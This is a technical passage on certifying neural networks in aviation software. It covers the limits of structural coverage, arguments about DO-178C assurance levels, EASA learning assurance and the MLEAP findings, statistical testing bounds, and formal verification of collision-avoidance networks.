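In the conventional program, dark objects have their own condition, so the coverage tool can detect a missing test. In the network, the response to dark objects depends on the size of a number, and coverage does not measure whether the tests exercise that number's effects. A test with a dark truck would have caught the fault, and a careful developer would have included one because the requirement in this toy example mentions dark objects. For a real camera, no requirement lists every combination of truck, light, angle and weather. The developer therefore needs an independent check on whether the tests are sufficient, which coverage provides for the conventional program but not for the network.

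Real networks behave like the toy network. *DeepXplore* (2017), a paper on testing neural networks, reports that ten randomly chosen inputs covered every line of code in each network it tested. Dmitriev and colleagues quote a stronger result from the same paper, that a single random input was enough.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* also proposed a replacement. Neuron coverage counts units instead of lines:

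neuron coverage = units that at least one test activates ÷ all units.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this measure as the counterpart of statement coverage. For the most common kind of unit, the "max(0, …)" kind used above, a test activates the unit if it makes the unit's output positive. The measure looked more demanding than code coverage because, in *DeepXplore*, the inputs that covered all the code activated fewer than 34 percent of the units.

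This does not solve the problem. In the toy network, the pale truck activates h1 and the empty runway activates h2, so neuron coverage is 100 percent with either version of the last weight. Requiring a test for every possible combination of active and inactive units would not help either, because the dark truck produces the same combination as the empty runway. That requirement would also be impossible to meet in practice. One of the networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system has 300 hidden units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

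Experiments on real networks also cast doubt on coverage as a measure of testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two inputs were enough to activate every unit in LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and that further tests could still find faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that raising coverage did not make networks more robust.

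*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) describes finer measures, which account for how strongly a unit responds and distinguish its main range from the boundaries. Such a measure could catch the fault in the toy, since the dark truck drives h2 far higher than the empty runway does. In real networks, however, natural images fill very little of the finely divided space that these measures define, while adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake) occur throughout it, according to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). The paper's preliminary experiments suggest that earlier testing tools found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, and that high coverage contributed little. A developer could therefore raise the coverage of the runway alert by generating pictures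 that no aircraft camera will ever take.

### Two gap analyses

Industry groups reached similar conclusions in 2020 and 2021. For AFE 87, the AVSI team reviewed more than 150 papers and judged the existing guidance "necessary but insufficient". It is necessary because the usual tests will find ordinary programming errors in the code that runs a network, but insufficient because that code can be correct even when the network is bad.

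Redman and colleagues also describe how lower confidence in a program makes redundant copies of it less useful. An aircraft maker can run the same program on several computers to protect against hardware failure, but this assumes that DO-178C has made design errors unlikely enough to ignore.

SAE International and EUROCAE, the standards bodies drafting ED-324/ARP6983, published their Statement of Concerns in 2021. SAE International's edition, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), covers the standards for software, hardware and whole systems, and sets out what a new standard would need. EUROCAE describes its edition, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), as an analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". According to Warwick's summary for Aviation Week, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns,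 Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the existing standards are inadequate for AI in safety-critical systems, and industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

That verdict is broad, and Dmitriev and colleagues objected that the Statement of Concerns did not examine the standards' individual objectives. When they examined the objectives themselves, they found that whether the verdict held depended on the assurance level.

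### The case for existing methods at Level D

Konstantin Dmitriev and Florian Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich and Johann Schumann of KBR, a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed a way to get a neural network approved without a new standard. Engineers would train the network before the software process begins, then give it to the programmers as a finished set of low-level requirements. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets engineers use an executable model of a design this way. The weights are still unreadable, but this does not matter at Level D, because at that level DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements and does not require structural coverage.

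The remaining objectives treat the software largely as a closed box. Engineers must write and review the high-level requirements, test the software with normal and abnormal inputs, and confirm that it works on its computer. They can do all of this with a neural network.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried the idea on a runway sign classifier, a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in a camera image. They described three versions:

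| Version | What it does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads signs aloud to the pilot | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the pilot and brakes if there is no reaction | C |
| Autonomy | Helps steer an aircraft without a pilot | B or A |

The team built the network for the first version. The requirements called for an average precision above 95 percent, a figure the team chose arbitrarily. They generated about 1,000 labelled images with a flight simulator, kept 500, and added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The trained network scored above 99 percent on the combined test images, and they concluded that it could meet every Level D objective.

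The score deserves some caution. The team defined precision as the share of real signs that the network found. Most engineers would call this recall, and it does not account for false detections, though the team checked for those in separate tests with abnormal images. The team also studied the network's failures on test images, then corrected the training data and retrained it, so those images influenced the result. The test set had only about 200 images. Even a perfect score on 200 independent images would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the network fails on less than about 1.5 percent of images.

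The main argument, which is about the objectives, still holds. Level D requires little examination of any program's internals, and regulators accept that for conventional software whose failure would have minor effects. Engineers who think existing methods are enough for modest functions therefore have a good case at this level. But in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) considered DO-178C incomplete for such systems and proposed their own process.

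### Two networks for Level C

The low-level objectives and statement coverage apply at Level C and above, and Level C is the level suggested earlier for the runway alert. In *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) looked for a way to avoid these requirements through the system's architecture. A year later, they built an example with two colleagues.

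Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, put a second network beside the first. The two had different designs and programming languages, and different people developed them. They also learned from images made with different flight simulators. A simple monitor compares their answers. It passes on the first network's answer only if both report the same kind of sign in roughly the same place, which it judges by drawing a box around each detection and calculating

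overlap = area the boxes share ÷ total area they cover.

If the result is below 0.32, the monitor marks the output as invalid. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time. They argued that under the rules for redundant systems, each network then needs only Level D, although the whole system is Level C.

They examined 23 objectives that Level C adds. They met 14 directly, and covered 4 by testing the network on a desktop computer instead of testing the final code. They relied on the architecture for the other 5, which include tracing the low-level requirements to the high-level ones, showing that tests cover the low-level requirements, and achieving statement coverage. The second network supports the argument that an undetected fault in one network matters less because the other will probably disagree, but it does not make the first network any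 easier to trace or cover.

The team found a partial substitute for traceability. They tagged each image with the requirements it served and counted the images under each tag. In one set of 552 images, 96 showed fog and only 48 showed snow. A reviewer can see from these counts that the set may need more images of snow, but not how the network responds to snow.

The argument from architecture depends on the two networks failing independently. If each misses one sign in 100 and the failures are unrelated, both will miss the same sign only once in 10,000. But glare or fog could easily make both miss the same sign. The team measured how closely the boxes overlapped, which is little evidence about shared failures. Luettig and colleagues note that nobody has proved that learned components can remain independent. The classifier was not part of any aircraft project, so no regulator had to decide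 whether the argument was good enough.

Dmitriev and colleagues compared the objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance on machine learning and found no counterpart to the ones about tracing and coverage. EASA seems to be looking for the missing confidence mainly in the training data and the learning process.

The team left the autonomous version for future work. At Levels B and A, the developer would also need decision coverage and MC/DC, which are as uninformative for a large network as for the toy one. A second network would also help less. If it again lowered the requirement by one level, a Level B system would need two Level C networks, and each would have to meet the objectives that a single network could not.

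## Training data and performance on unseen inputs

Where tracing and structural coverage fall short, EASA looks for evidence in how the developer gathered the data, trained the network and tested the result. It calls this learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and the training. The main concern is generalisation, or how well a trained network performs on inputs that were not in its training data. For example, a runway alert system might recognise every truck in its training images but miss one in service.

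### The W-shaped process

Learning assurance came out of two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops neural-network flight software. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing guidance system as its example. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied a system that finds other aircraft in camera images. Engineers call the resulting reports CoDANN I and CoDANN II. EASA described the first as a major step towards defining learning assurance, but noted that it rested on certain assumptions and one use case.

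Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming back up the right. CoDANN I put a second V inside the first for the learning, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, an updated edition of the second report, go through the steps. For the runway alert, they might look like this:

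1. **Requirements.** The team works out what the network must achieve and defines its operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. This might be daylight, paved runways and at least five kilometres of visibility. The ODD leads to requirements for the data, such as how many images must show rain.
2. **Data management.** The team collects images, labels each one "blocked" or "clear", and divides them into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
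3. **Learning process management.** Before training, the team chooses the candidate designs, the measures of performance, the rule for picking a winner, and the software and computers it will use.
4. **Model training.** The team trains the candidates on the training set, compares them on the validation set, adjusts them and repeats this until it has one network.
5. **Learning process verification.** The team runs that network on the test set, which it has not used until now. It estimates how well the network generalises and passes the failures on to the safety assessment.
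6. **Model implementation.** Programmers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training. They may round the weights to save time and memory.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** The team measures speed and memory use on the real hardware and checks that the conversion has not made the network less accurate.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** A separate check establishes that the team used the data correctly throughout, and that the data are complete and representative.
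9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers test the whole alert against its system requirements, as they would any other equipment.

The test set is only useful while it stays unseen. Cima and colleagues correct a passage in CoDANN I that was unclear on this point. They warn that a team testing several networks on the same test set must control that reuse carefully, or it may pick the network that happens to suit those particular images.

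Daedalean later tested, in a study with the FAA, whether the process could satisfy the intent of the American rules, again using landing guidance, according to a press release that AVweb carried. In Europe, EASA's *Concept Paper* turned the steps into objectives for applicants in 2024, although it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The steps are sensible, but a developer still has to find out how many images are enough, from how many airports, and how many errors a regulator will tolerate.

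### Describing the operating conditions

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, divide an operational design domain (ODD) into two parts. The taxonomy lists parameters, such as altitude or visibility, and their ranges. The ontology describes how the parameters depend on each other, for example how landing speed depends on the weather. Experts usually write both early in development. They can often state the ranges easily, but some of the dependencies are almost impossible to define in advance.

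The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten parameters with five bands each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost ten million, so a set of 100,000 images could cover only about one in a hundred of them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly says that nobody can list every possible driving situation. It also says that the tree diagrams car makers use to organise their tests are too simple for a complex ODD.

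The first step, specifying the operating conditions, is also somewhat circular. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that developers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify those conditions. The paper, which deals with vision-based landing, adds that limits on the system do not always match limits on the data. For example, a runway five kilometres away looks quite different with the sun behind the camera than with the sun in front of it, even though the visibility is the same.

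Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, reverse the usual order and derive the ODD from data that the developer has already collected. Each record becomes a point whose coordinates are the operating conditions at that moment. The method then works as follows:

1. Merge records that are practically identical.
2. Give each remaining point an affinity function, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance.
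3. For any new condition, combine the affinities a₁ to aₙ from all the points:

   total affinity = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ).

4. Count the condition as inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. The developer sets this threshold with records held back for the purpose, so that it wrongly excludes only a small, chosen share of valid conditions.
5. If the developer knows of conditions that lie outside the ODD, narrow the functions around them until their total affinity is low enough.

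Suppose the threshold is 0.7, and a new combination of wind and speed has an affinity of 0.6 with one recorded flight and 0.5 with another. The total is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the combination is inside, although neither flight alone would have been enough.

The same data always produce the same ODD, regardless of the order in which the developer enters them. A regulator could therefore reproduce the result, which isn't possible with an expert's judgement. The team tested the method on artificial data and one real aviation case.

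The operational design domain (ODD) depends on the data the developer collected. If no flight took place in snow, the ODD will exclude snow, but aircraft will still meet it. Someone also has to decide which parameters to record, and is unlikely to include the colour of airport vehicles until a network has failed to detect one.

The method also ignores how often each condition occurs. The team keeps those counts as supporting evidence, but they do not affect the shape of the ODD. For a failure rate, they are essential:

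failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of time in the condition × failure rate in that condition).

A network might miss 1 percent of trucks in clear air and 20 percent in fog. It would then miss about 2 percent overall at an airport with fog 5 percent of the time, but 6.7 percent at one with fog 30 percent of the time. The failure rate differs even though the frozen network is the same at both airports, so a developer cannot state that rate without saying where and when the aircraft will fly.

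### Trials without a failure

As with Zakrzewski's random samples, the chance that N independent trials all pass is about e^(−pN), where p is the failure rate per trial. To be 95 percent confident about an upper limit, find the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance. This gives pN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/N.

The table applies this to the ceilings for each class of failure. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

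| Failure condition | Ceiling per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

These figures are minimums, because a single failure during the test for a major condition would raise the requirement from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. A system that only just meets the maximum failure rate would have a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in the first 300,000 hours, and a system ten times better would still have about a 25 percent chance. The count should start again every time the developer retrains the network, unless there is a good argument that the old hours still apply.

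Ordinary flying would mainly test the runway alert for false alarms, because blocked runways are so rare that 300,000 hours might include hardly any. Evidence about how often the alert misses a truck on the runway has to come from staged approaches or simulation, where the developer decides what the trucks look like and where they stand. The trials are then independent of each other only to the extent that the developer has varied them well.

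### Why video adds so few trials

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 1,800 images during the last minute of an approach, so 56 approaches give about 100,000 images. If each image counted as a separate trial and the network got every one right, the formula would put its failure rate below 0.003 percent.

But consecutive frames show the same truck on the same runway in the same light. If glare hides the truck in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next, so the second frame provides almost no new information.

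Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent trials a group of related ones is worth. If n frames come from one approach, and r is the correlation between the errors in any two of them, then

equivalent independent trials = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If the correlation between frames is 0.5, an approach of 1,800 frames counts as about 2 independent trials. The 56 approaches then count as about 111 trials rather than 100,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 2.7 percent, 900 times the limit for 100,000 independent trials. The developer would learn much more from one frame from each of 1,000 different approaches.

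The same problem can make the test set unreliable. If a team shuffles all its frames and divides them at random, almost every test image will have a nearly identical image in the training set. The network can then score well by memorizing the approach. To avoid this, the team has to put all frames from the same approach, and preferably from the same airport, in the same set.

### From a safety target to an error rate per image

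Regulators need more than a good estimate of the errors per image to judge whether an aircraft is safe. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works out how such errors relate to safety for an emergency braking system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, adapted the system from a design by Dmitriev and others.

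A missing alert is a minor failure here, because the pilots are also watching for signs. Missing alerts may therefore occur at a rate of at most 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety assessment divides this limit among the parts of the system and allows the network to miss at most 2 in every 10,000 signs.

As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign only if the network fails on 7 or more. If the images were independent and the network missed each with probability p, the probability of missing the sign would be

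P(miss the sign) = sum from k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(12 − k),

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. At p = 0.1, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000. It reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss no more than 10 percent of images, a figure that many networks could meet.

Pai also calculates how many test images are needed to confirm such a figure. The measured error rate has to be close to the true one, and Pai allows a difference of 0.012, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

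number of images ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the allowed difference and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the answer is 26,393 independent images.

The weak point is the assumption that errors on the 12 images are independent. If the network's only misses came from glare that hid one sign in ten in all 12 images, it would miss 10 percent of images and still meet the requirement for single images. But it would also miss 10 percent of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

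Pai acknowledges that the frames are correlated and uses the independent model only to write the requirements. To verify the system, the developer has to use realistic sequences and check the rate of missed signs as well as missed images. By the 3/N rule, verifying the rate of missed signs would take 15,000 independent encounters with a sign and no misses. The method is still valuable because it derives the target for single images from a safety objective instead of leaving the developer to pick one.

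### A guarantee based on the size of the network

A developer could try to derive a guarantee from the training images instead of testing the finished network on new ones. Learning theory offers such guarantees, called generalisation bounds. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) describes their general form, in which the gap between the true error and the measured error is at most a term that depends on the model's complexity and shrinks as the number of samples grows.

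A simple version follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For one network chosen in advance, the chance that its error on m independent images differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Training does not choose a network in advance, though. It selects one because it does well on these very images. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are K of them, the chance that any one breaks the limit is at most K times as large. Setting this to δ and solving for ε gives

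true error ≤ training error + √[(ln K + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

The term ln K represents the network's capacity, meaning how many different functions it could learn.

A network with a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2^32,000,000 possible versions, so ln K is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, dividing ln K by twice the number of images and taking the square root gives about 10.5. The theory then guarantees that the network's true error is no more than its training error plus 1,050 percentage points. Error can't exceed 100 percent, so this guarantee gives no useful limit. To bring the gap down to one percentage point, the developer would need about 110 billion independent images.

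The formula must cover the worst network that could fit the data, including one that has memorised all 100,000 images and guesses on any others. Training rarely produces such a network, but the formula's bound does not reflect this.

A separate test set gives a much tighter estimate of the network's error. Because the developer fixes the network before the test, the number of candidate networks, K, is 1, and 100,000 independent test images determine the error to within 0.43 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the number of weights. If the team fixes 100 networks beforehand and tests them all on the same images, the margin grows only to 0.64 points. However, a margin of 0.43 points is still far too wide to confirm a failure rate of one in 100,000, and the calculation assumes that the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will encounter.

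### What EASA's research project found

EASA commissioned the MLEAP project to find concrete ways of meeting its learning assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis worked on it for two years. They examined data, generalisation and robustness in three use cases: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and the networks that replace the table in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system.

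The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), calculates generalisation bounds for real networks. The table shows the smallest of four bounds in each case, before and after training, and a value above 1 provides no guarantee.

| Use case | Parameters | Target | Best bound before training | Best bound after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | 310 million | At most 10% word errors | 810 | 7 |
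| Damage inspection (dents) | 7 million | 95% accuracy | 2,250 | 15 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 per network | Reproduce the table | 0.02 | 0.008 |

The project estimated that a useful bound for the two large networks would require more than a billion training samples. The bounds were tight for ACAS Xu because its networks are small and its data is plentiful. Each network was trained on over 13 million entries in the table, or about 1,000 per parameter.

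Even with a tight bound, ACAS Xu may be unsafe, because a small error can change its command. The network calculates a score for each possible command and the system picks the one with the lowest score, but two scores may differ by only 1 percent. In one simulation, the network commanded a sharp turn to avoid a distant drone where the original table specified a slight one. Comparison with the table can also be too strict. When two drones meet head-on, turning left or right may work equally well, but the test counts a turn as an error if the table specifies the opposite direction.

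The other two use cases fell short of their targets at first. Airbus had trained its speech model on recordings from French airports, and it performed worse on other accents. The first damage detector performed poorly on its test images, partly because it had too little data for its size. A newer model reached about 95 percent and came closest to the goal, but a safety engineer would also need to know whether the remaining 5 percent are faint scratches or serious dents.

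*MLEAP Final Report*, the project's summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identifies more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods tested could isolate even some of these factors. All of them needed expert interpretation, and those for speech data gave no helpful results. Almost no tools exist for assessing completeness and representativeness. An objective measure would require knowing everything the system could encounter and how often, and a developer who already knew that would have little need for the measure.

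Completeness and representativeness also conflict. A representative set of runway images would contain almost no blocked runways, so the network would hardly learn what one looks like. The developer has to add many more, but then the set no longer reflects normal flying. Galibert and colleagues want developers to document and justify this trade-off. They offer methods to help, but no figure for the right balance.

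The project examined robustness, meaning whether a network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Most available methods can establish this only around one input at a time. For example, they might show that no small change in brightness affects the answer for a particular photograph of a truck, but that result does not apply to other photographs. A stable answer can also be wrong. Robustness is again easier to assess for ACAS Xu, because it has only a few inputs and each has a physical meaning.

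Galibert and colleagues arranged their recommendations into six steps that follow the W, with instructions to go back and improve the data if the network misses its target. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence, including statistical tests, simulation, error analysis, and conformal prediction. In conformal prediction, the network gives a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one in, say, 95 percent of cases. That rate is an average over all cases, so the set could contain the right answer much less often in fog. The project tried conformal prediction only briefly.

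EASA (2024) planned to use the findings in its rulemaking and in the work on ED-324. The findings give developers a good list of things to examine, but the list has no thresholds. MLEAP also puts the word "guarantee" in quotation marks whenever it uses it to describe the combined result.

### Small domains and modest functions

Some of these difficulties are smaller when a company gives its network a simpler task. Small networks can have useful generalisation bounds, as ACAS Xu shows. Biggs and Guedj (2022), in *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, also obtained informative bounds for networks with a single hidden layer. They used two standard sets of small images, which are much simpler than views from a cockpit, but the inputs to a network that reads a few sensors may be simpler still.

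A minor function also needs far less testing. In Pai's example, aircraft encounter an average of two no-entry signs per flight, so 15,000 encounters would take 7,500 flights. Twenty aircraft flying twice a day could complete them in about six months, a normal length for a flight test programme. During these flights, the system would record its decisions but not alert the pilots.

These aircraft would keep passing the same signs, but those are the only signs that matter if the company seeks approval only for the five airports the aircraft serve. The repeated encounters then test the system under conditions that vary, such as weather, light and dirt on the lens. The company still has to show that it has covered these conditions and that the system will not operate anywhere else, but this is a much smaller task than collecting a fair sample of the world's airports.

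Pai acknowledges that the example's requirements are too optimistic, because it assumes that there are no other signs or objects the network could mistake for a no-entry sign and does not yet deal with false alarms. No-entry signs also have a standard design, whereas the runway alert has to recognise anything from a fuel truck to a snowplough. As a Level C function, the alert also has a ceiling 100 times lower.

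DO-178C does not require conventional software to demonstrate a failure rate, but Pai expects regulators to require one from learned components. Defenders of existing methods can reasonably question this difference. For Level D, the extra requirement is hard to justify if the data are good. At higher levels, reviewers cannot assess a large network by reading its design, so the case for approval has to rest more on measured performance.

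## Mathematical proof of a network's behaviour

A network can pass every test a developer runs and still fail on an image that nobody tried. Formal verification addresses this by proving a statement about every input in a chosen region. Zakrzewski used a grid to do this for fuel gauges with a few inputs. Newer tools work on a network's weights and can handle far larger networks. But they need an exact statement to prove, and nobody knows how to write one for camera images.

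### How a proof works

The developer starts with a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet throughout it. A tool writes the network as a set of equations and adds the opposite of the condition. A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy everything at once. If it finds some, they give a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property. If it establishes that no such numbers exist, the property is proved. If it runs out of time first, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

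The toy runway alert from the discussion of structural coverage, which compares a patch of runway with the pavement around it, is small enough to check by hand:

```
h1    = max(0, patch - around)
h2    = max(0, around - patch)
score = h1 + h2
alert = score > 0.3
```

Engineers call a "max(0, …)" unit a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose the alert has to sound for every dark truck on pale concrete, where the patch has a brightness between 0 and 0.3 and the pavement between 0.7 and 1. We can work out the possible range of each number in turn:

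- patch − around lies between −1 and −0.4, so h1 is always 0.
- around − patch lies between 0.4 and 1, and so does h2.
- The score therefore lies between 0.4 and 1, which is always above 0.3.

This proves the property for every such truck. In the faulty version of the network, which multiplies h2 by 0.2, the same steps give a score between 0.08 and 0.2, so the alert never sounds. Two tests with full structural coverage had missed that fault.

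This method, interval bound propagation, is fast but often too cautious. Suppose the alert also has to stay silent on an empty runway, where both brightness values lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Each hidden unit then lies between 0 and 0.2, so the method puts the upper limit of the score at 0.4. That is above 0.3 and proves nothing. The limit is too high because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent, although only one of them can be positive at a time. Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

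- If the patch is at least as bright as the pavement, h2 is 0 and the score is at most 0.2.
- If the patch is darker, h1 is 0 and the score is again at most 0.2.

Every ReLU can double the number of cases, so a practical solver has to avoid nearly all of these splits.

### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

The ACAS Xu system for unmanned aircraft either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or commands a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated scores for these five options in advance for 120 million combinations of distance, direction, speed and other conditions, and stored the scores in a table.

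The collision avoidance table was too big for older aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that it took up more than 2 GB even after a 180-fold reduction, while those computers needed it to be under about 120 MB. Newer computers have enough memory, but certifying them is slow and expensive.

The team trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the table. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network allowed 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000, against 1.55 for the table, because it interpolated more smoothly between the stored points. However, it took 50 times as long to produce an answer. The team therefore divided the table into 45 parts, by the previous command and the time until the two aircraft would lose vertical separation, and trained a small network on each. These networks were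 slightly faster than the table and about as safe in simulation, although they reversed the direction of their commands a little more often.

Simulations cannot cover every encounter, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to prove properties of a prototype set of these networks. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs, while earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Their solver, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear conditions. It represents each ReLU by two numbers, one before and one after the "max" operation, and while searching it allows pairs that do not satisfy that operation. It corrects these pairs one by one, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

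The table shows some of the results, with the total time for all the networks that gave an answer.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
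| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Proved for 42 networks each | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network commands a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never commands a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous weak left turn, the network reports "clear of conflict" or continues the turn | Counterexample for 1 network | 11 hours |

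The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to retrain it. The 35 networks in the second row strongly favoured repeating their previous command, even when the other aircraft was far away. The engineers later decided, however, that this was acceptable, which meant that the property was wrong.

These properties also concern single decisions, whereas a collision depends on a series of them. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) calculated every way an encounter could develop and proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe. The proof assumes limits on how the aircraft move, and encounters could become unsafe under looser limits. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez,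 Johnson and colleagues (2023) did something similar for five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, including the switching between them, and proved the aircraft safe in every scenario they proposed. But in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) found thousands of unsafe counterexamples in networks they had trained on a simplified collision-avoidance policy.

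The networks do not seem to have replaced the tables in the system standardised for use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) still describes ACAS X as relying on precalculated data. It mentions neural networks as one way to shrink the data, though some of it is lost. In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of the equipment maker Collins Aerospace listed ACAS Xu among the applications where machine learning is "not necessary" but saves memory or computing time. The most famous proofs about an aircraft network therefore concern one that had a conventional alternative. The proofs were possible because engineers already knew from that alternative what the network should do.

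### A network with no table behind it

*Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) examines a Boeing network that learned to avoid collisions by trial and error in a simulator. Training penalised the network for coming within 2,000 metres of another aircraft and rewarded it for returning to its route. It had eight inputs, 128 ReLUs and one output, a turn rate of up to three degrees per second. It had already flown in an experiment with two light aircraft.

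The team used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to ask whether the network would ever make a turn that reduced the distance below 2,000 metres when a different turn would have avoided this. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, and distance is not linear, so they first had to simplify the problem. They showed that if both aircraft fly at the same speed and the other one is on the right, the distance shrinks when

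right turn in the next second > other aircraft's heading − own heading.

For example, if the other aircraft's heading is one degree further right, a right turn of two degrees brings the two aircraft closer together, but flying straight does not. Because the network can turn its aircraft by at most three degrees in a second, its choice matters only if the headings differ by less than three degrees.

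Marabou found violations at every position of the other aircraft that the team sampled. The network also behaved unexpectedly in five of six typical encounters, including a head-on approach and an aircraft coming from the right. In another test, changing the inputs by 0.02 on their normalised scale switched the network's command from a strong left turn to a right turn, which could make an aircraft swing back and forth.

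The authors think the simulator rarely produced situations at the 2,000-metre boundary the network was supposed to protect, so the network had little chance to learn what to do there. They suggest adding the counterexamples to its training. The violations would not necessarily have led to collisions, because aircraft with such similar headings approach each other at only a few metres per second. The test aircraft also had a monitor and a backup planner. Still, the flights were not enough to show how the network behaved at that boundary.

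### How large a network the tools can handle

Developers of these tools compete every year in VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Thirteen tools took part in the following year, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks varied enormously in size:

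| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 5 | Correct scores in a region of encounters |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Sensible estimates as sensor readings change |
| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | Output within set limits |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same answer after tiny changes to the pixels |
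| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Same answer after tiny changes to the pixels |

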